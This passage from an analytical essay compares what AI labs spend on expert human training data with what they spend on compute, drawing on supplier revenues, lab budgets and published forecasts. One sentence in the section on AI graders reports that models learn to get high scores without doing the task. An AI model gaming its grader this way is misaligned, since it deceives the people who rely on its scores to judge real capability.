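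The two sums cover different buyers. For example, the suppliers' revenue includes the roughly $150 million that Google paid Scale in 2024, but none of the six models is Google's.

The list also leaves out expensive runs such as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained between May and September 2024 but released in early 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of those ranges give a cost of about $390 million. If the suppliers' revenue was about $2 billion, the ratio of 3.1 implies that the six runs cost about $650 million. Adding GPT-4.5 alone would then lower the ratio to about 1.9.

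Leaving experiments out of compute costs matters more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only a tenth of it on final training runs. The largest human-data suppliers received $2.1–2.4 billion from all their customers that year. Even if OpenAI had bought everything they sold, its data spending would have been less than half its research compute spending, and about 30% of the two combined.

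The $5 billion is uncertain. It comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion. Without the doubling, the estimate would be $4 billion, still well above the suppliers' total. TechSpot gives OpenAI's research and development expense for 2024 as $7.81 billion, which is large enough to include $5 billion of compute.

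### The 88-fold growth figure

Zhu and Kang also report that data labeling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while final-run compute grew 1.3-fold. The suppliers' total revenue can't have grown that much. If they earned about $2 billion in 2024, 88-fold growth would mean they earned only $23 million between them in 2023. Scale would have had to grow from less than $23 million to $870 million in a year, when its smaller competitor Turing already had $100 million of annual recurring revenue.

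Zhu and Kang attribute the growth figure largely to Mercor and don't expect such growth to continue. But Mercor earned only about $10 million in 2024, less than 1% of the companies' total revenue, so it could hardly have changed the total. It could have raised an average of the companies' separate growth rates. If three suppliers doubled their revenue and a fourth grew 346-fold from almost nothing, the average growth factor would be 88, although total revenue would only have about doubled. Zhu and Kang may have calculated an average like this.

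The 1.3 figure for compute is also a weak guide to the trend, because it depends on which models are in each year's list. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) studied 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, they found that the cost of final training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9).

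### MiniMax-M1 and SkyRL-SQL

Zhu and Kang support their ratio with two models whose developers published both the compute cost and the amount of training data. In both cases the price of the data is an assumption.

MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model from MiniMax, used about 140,000 samples and $500,000 of compute for reinforcement learning. At an assumed $100 per sample, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used about 600 samples and $360 of compute. At the same price per sample, the data would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much.

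Zhu and Kang note that even if their price estimates were ten times too high, data would still cost about 3 and 17 times as much as compute. For MiniMax-M1, data and compute would cost the same if samples averaged $3.57 each. The average could easily be that low if many problems came from existing collections or another model wrote the answers. Zhu and Kang say their $100 figure applies only to human labeling. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, though it is not clear whether MiniMax used any of them for M1.

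The compute figures also leave out most of the training, because both developers started from pretrained models and the $500,000 and $360 cover only the reinforcement learning. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, according to Denain and Wu. Even if the $14 million is right, it is about 10% of that.

Frontier labs probably use far more compute per task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the amount for their company Mechanize, which sells environments. They assumed that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, writes 500,000 tokens (pieces of words) per attempt, and costs $15 per million tokens to run:

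$$64 \times 500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$480$$

This $480 is more than 130 times the $3.57 of compute per sample for MiniMax-M1. Erdil and colleagues also assumed that labs use each task five times, which brings the compute cost to $2,400 per task. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task, human data would then make up between 8% and 45% of the combined cost of the task and its compute. The $15 used in the estimate is what customers paid to use Grok 4, so it includes profit. If the compute costs labs a third as much, the range becomes 20% to 71%. Including pretraining and other experiments would lower human data's share.

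### OpenAI's share by measure of compute

OpenAI's plan to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 allows a comparison within one company and one year. The answer depends heavily on the measure of compute:

| What the $1 billion is compared with | Amount | Human data's share |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs, if they were 10% of research compute as in 2024 | $0.9 billion | 53% |
| Research compute, as projected | $9 billion | 10% |
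| All compute | About $17 billion | 6% |
| All research and development expense | $19.18 billion | 5% |

The first three rows use the data share formula. The last is a simple fraction because the expense presumably already includes human data. The figure for all compute is a third of the $50 billion that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expected the company to spend in 2026. According to Epoch AI, he testified that this was three times the 2025 amount.

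Epoch AI used projections from late 2025 to break down about $9.7 billion of Anthropic's costs that year into $4.1 billion for research compute, $2.7 billion for serving customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Human data was part of the $2.9 billion, so it was at most 41% of Anthropic's combined spending on human data and research compute. If Anthropic had spent $1 billion on human data that year, the share would have been 20%.

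The same breakdown covers MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts before going public. If all their costs other than compute and staff went to human data, it would make up 38% of MiniMax's combined spending on research compute and data, and 21% of Z.ai's. Those costs also include marketing and offices, so the true shares must be lower unless the companies employ many annotators as staff. None of these companies spends close to three times as much on human data as on research compute.

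Older cost breakdowns are of little use for estimating the data share. Cottier and colleagues' breakdown for GPT-4 and three other models has no line for human data, and they list data acquisition among the "potentially significant" costs that their method neglects. They also assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final training run. Epoch AI's later figures for OpenAI imply a multiple of about ten, although those figures cover all of the company's research, not just one model.

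The highest ratios of data cost to training cost are based on what writers might be owed, not what labs spend. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel priced the text used in pretraining as if workers had typed it at 30 words a minute for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. On that basis, the text for GPT-4 would have cost 300 times as much as the training run, and the text for DeepSeek-V3 6,000 times as much. The estimates are deliberately low. By the same method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce.

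### Growth in human data and compute

OpenAI's plans imply that human data will shrink relative to compute, at least at first. Its planned spending on human data starts at $1 billion in 2025 and grows about 52% a year. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that the company forecasts training costs of $32 billion in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027. Human data would equal 4.7% of training costs in 2026 and 3.5% in 2027, compared with about 11% of research compute in 2025.

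Under the forecasts used here, human data spending would fall sharply relative to compute in 2026 and 2027, then recover slightly in 2028–2030. The Decoder puts OpenAI's training costs through 2030 at nearly $440 billion, which leaves about $343 billion for 2028–2030. With the same 52% growth, human data would cost almost $17 billion over those three years, or 4.9% of training costs.

This calculation combines forecasts made at different times. The human data plan dates from September 2025. OpenAI raised its spending forecasts a few months later and may have raised its human data budget too. Barber and Denain cite an earlier projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026. Human data would be 8% of that, so the share still falls from 11% under the older projections, but by much less.

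To keep human data at 11% of training costs in 2026, OpenAI would have to spend about $3.5 billion on it. Suppliers' revenues suggest that the five frontier labs together will spend $3.1–7.6 billion this year, so OpenAI's spending would be nearly half of the highest estimate and more than the lowest. Some of that spending could be wages for in-house annotators, which suppliers' revenues don't include.

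Data suppliers' revenues across the industry have also grown more slowly than compute spending. A November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending is growing 3-fold a year at OpenAI and 4-fold at Anthropic. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

| Spending | Growth | Period |
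|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's planned human data | 1.5 times a year | 2025–2030 |
| Six large data suppliers' revenue | 1.3–1.5 times | 2024 to 2025 |
| Six large data suppliers' revenue | 1.6–2.0 times | 2025 to 2026 |
| Mercor's revenue | 3.4 times | 2025 to first half of 2026, annualized |
| OpenAI's compute | 3 times a year | Recent years |
| Anthropic's compute | 4 times a year | Since 2023 |

If labs' spending on human data doubled in a year while their compute spending tripled, the ratio of data to compute spending would fall by a third. The estimate for 2026 may be too low, because it assumes no growth at Surge, Scale and Turing. But those three would have had to more than double their combined revenue for the six suppliers' total to triple. The compute figures include the cost of serving customers, so spending on research compute may have grown more slowly than total compute spending.

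Mercor is the exception. Its annualized revenue in the first half of 2026 was 3.4 times its 2025 total. The midpoints of those periods are nine months apart, so revenue was growing about fivefold a year. The company reportedly expected a run rate of $2.8 billion by the end of the year. If all suppliers had grown this fast, the data share would be rising. But some of Mercor's growth probably came from work that competitors lost. Scale's 2025 revenue was about half of what it had expected before its deal with Meta, and Google planned to move its work away from Scale after the deal.

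Zhu and Kang expected data costs to keep growing rapidly and compute costs to grow more slowly as chips got cheaper. Their forecast for data has been fairly accurate, but compute spending has grown faster than data spending.

### Reasons the share could rise

The main argument for a rise is that free data is running out, which would force labs to pay for more of the data they use. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue estimates that only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text exist, and argues that hard tasks for reinforcement learning are becoming scarce too. He estimates data suppliers' current revenue at roughly $7 billion a year, and expects labs to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030.

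Growth from $7 billion in 2026 to willdepue's $100 billion in 2030 would be about 94% a year. This is much faster than OpenAI's plan but slower than recent growth in compute, so the share would rise only if compute growth slowed to less than about 2-fold a year. That could happen, since OpenAI forecasts that its training costs will roughly double in 2027 and then average about $114 billion a year over the following three years. However, the $100 billion also includes licensed and privately held data, so spending on human data would be lower.

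Experts may also become more valuable as models improve. Dwarkesh, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, argues that teaching a model each new skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples and grading criteria, and he expects the data industry to earn tens of billions of dollars a year soon. willdepue adds that a small improvement can be worth a lot if it lets a model do a whole job rather than 99% of it. Mercor's chief executive, Foody, wrote in November 2026 that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

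Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, the clearest evidence from that year that human data is getting more expensive. 茄子 reports that Mercor expects 56% in 2030. At that margin, a lab would pay $193 an hour for an expert who earns $85, about 52% more than the $127 it would pay at a 33% margin. Over four years, that is an increase of about 11% a year, too little to keep up with spending on compute unless labs also buy many more hours.

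More reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily raise the data share, because it uses more compute as well as more tasks. Erdil and colleagues argue that labs should spend more on each task as the compute per task grows, since a bad task wastes the compute used on it. If they are right that the two costs rise in proportion, the data share of reinforcement learning would stay about the same. In August 2025 they predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. A few months later, Barber and Denain's interviewees reported $200 to $2,000 per task, still mostly below the prediction.

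### Reasons the share could fall

A lab pays for a task once but pays for compute each time it trains on the task. With the Mechanize numbers, a $2,000 task makes up 81% of the combined cost after one training run and 45% after five. Labs also use a model's successful attempts as examples for later training, which requires more compute but little new human work.

Each attempt is also getting longer. Erdil and colleagues cite an Epoch AI finding that the length of models' transcripts was growing about 5-fold a year. If the price per token stayed the same, task prices would have to rise 5-fold a year to keep up. A fall in the price of computing would offset some of that increase. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that reinforcement learning is so expensive because a model may write thousands or millions of tokens before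 it finds out whether its answer was right, whereas in pretraining it learns something from every token.

AI graders shift more of the cost from people to compute. Once an expert has written the grading criteria, a language model can apply them to every attempt in every run. Barber and Denain describe grading as typically automatic, done by software tests or a language model. This saves a lot of routine judging but adds some expert work. People still have to write and check the criteria, and Barber and Denain's interviewees said it takes many rounds of work to stop models from getting high scores without doing the task.

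Synthetic data also shifts cost from people to compute, but the evidence that it replaces human data at frontier labs is weaker. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that synthetic data is not yet replacing real data in pretraining. Labs buy little human data for that stage anyway, so spending depends more on whether models can write good expert tasks for post-training.

Finally, labs may not be able to buy good human data as fast as they can add compute. One environment founder told Barber and Denain that the difficulty of making more tasks without lowering their quality limited the company's revenue. Others said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Labs can order compute years ahead. Anthropic has compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Keeping human data at even 5% of that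 would mean spending $40 billion.
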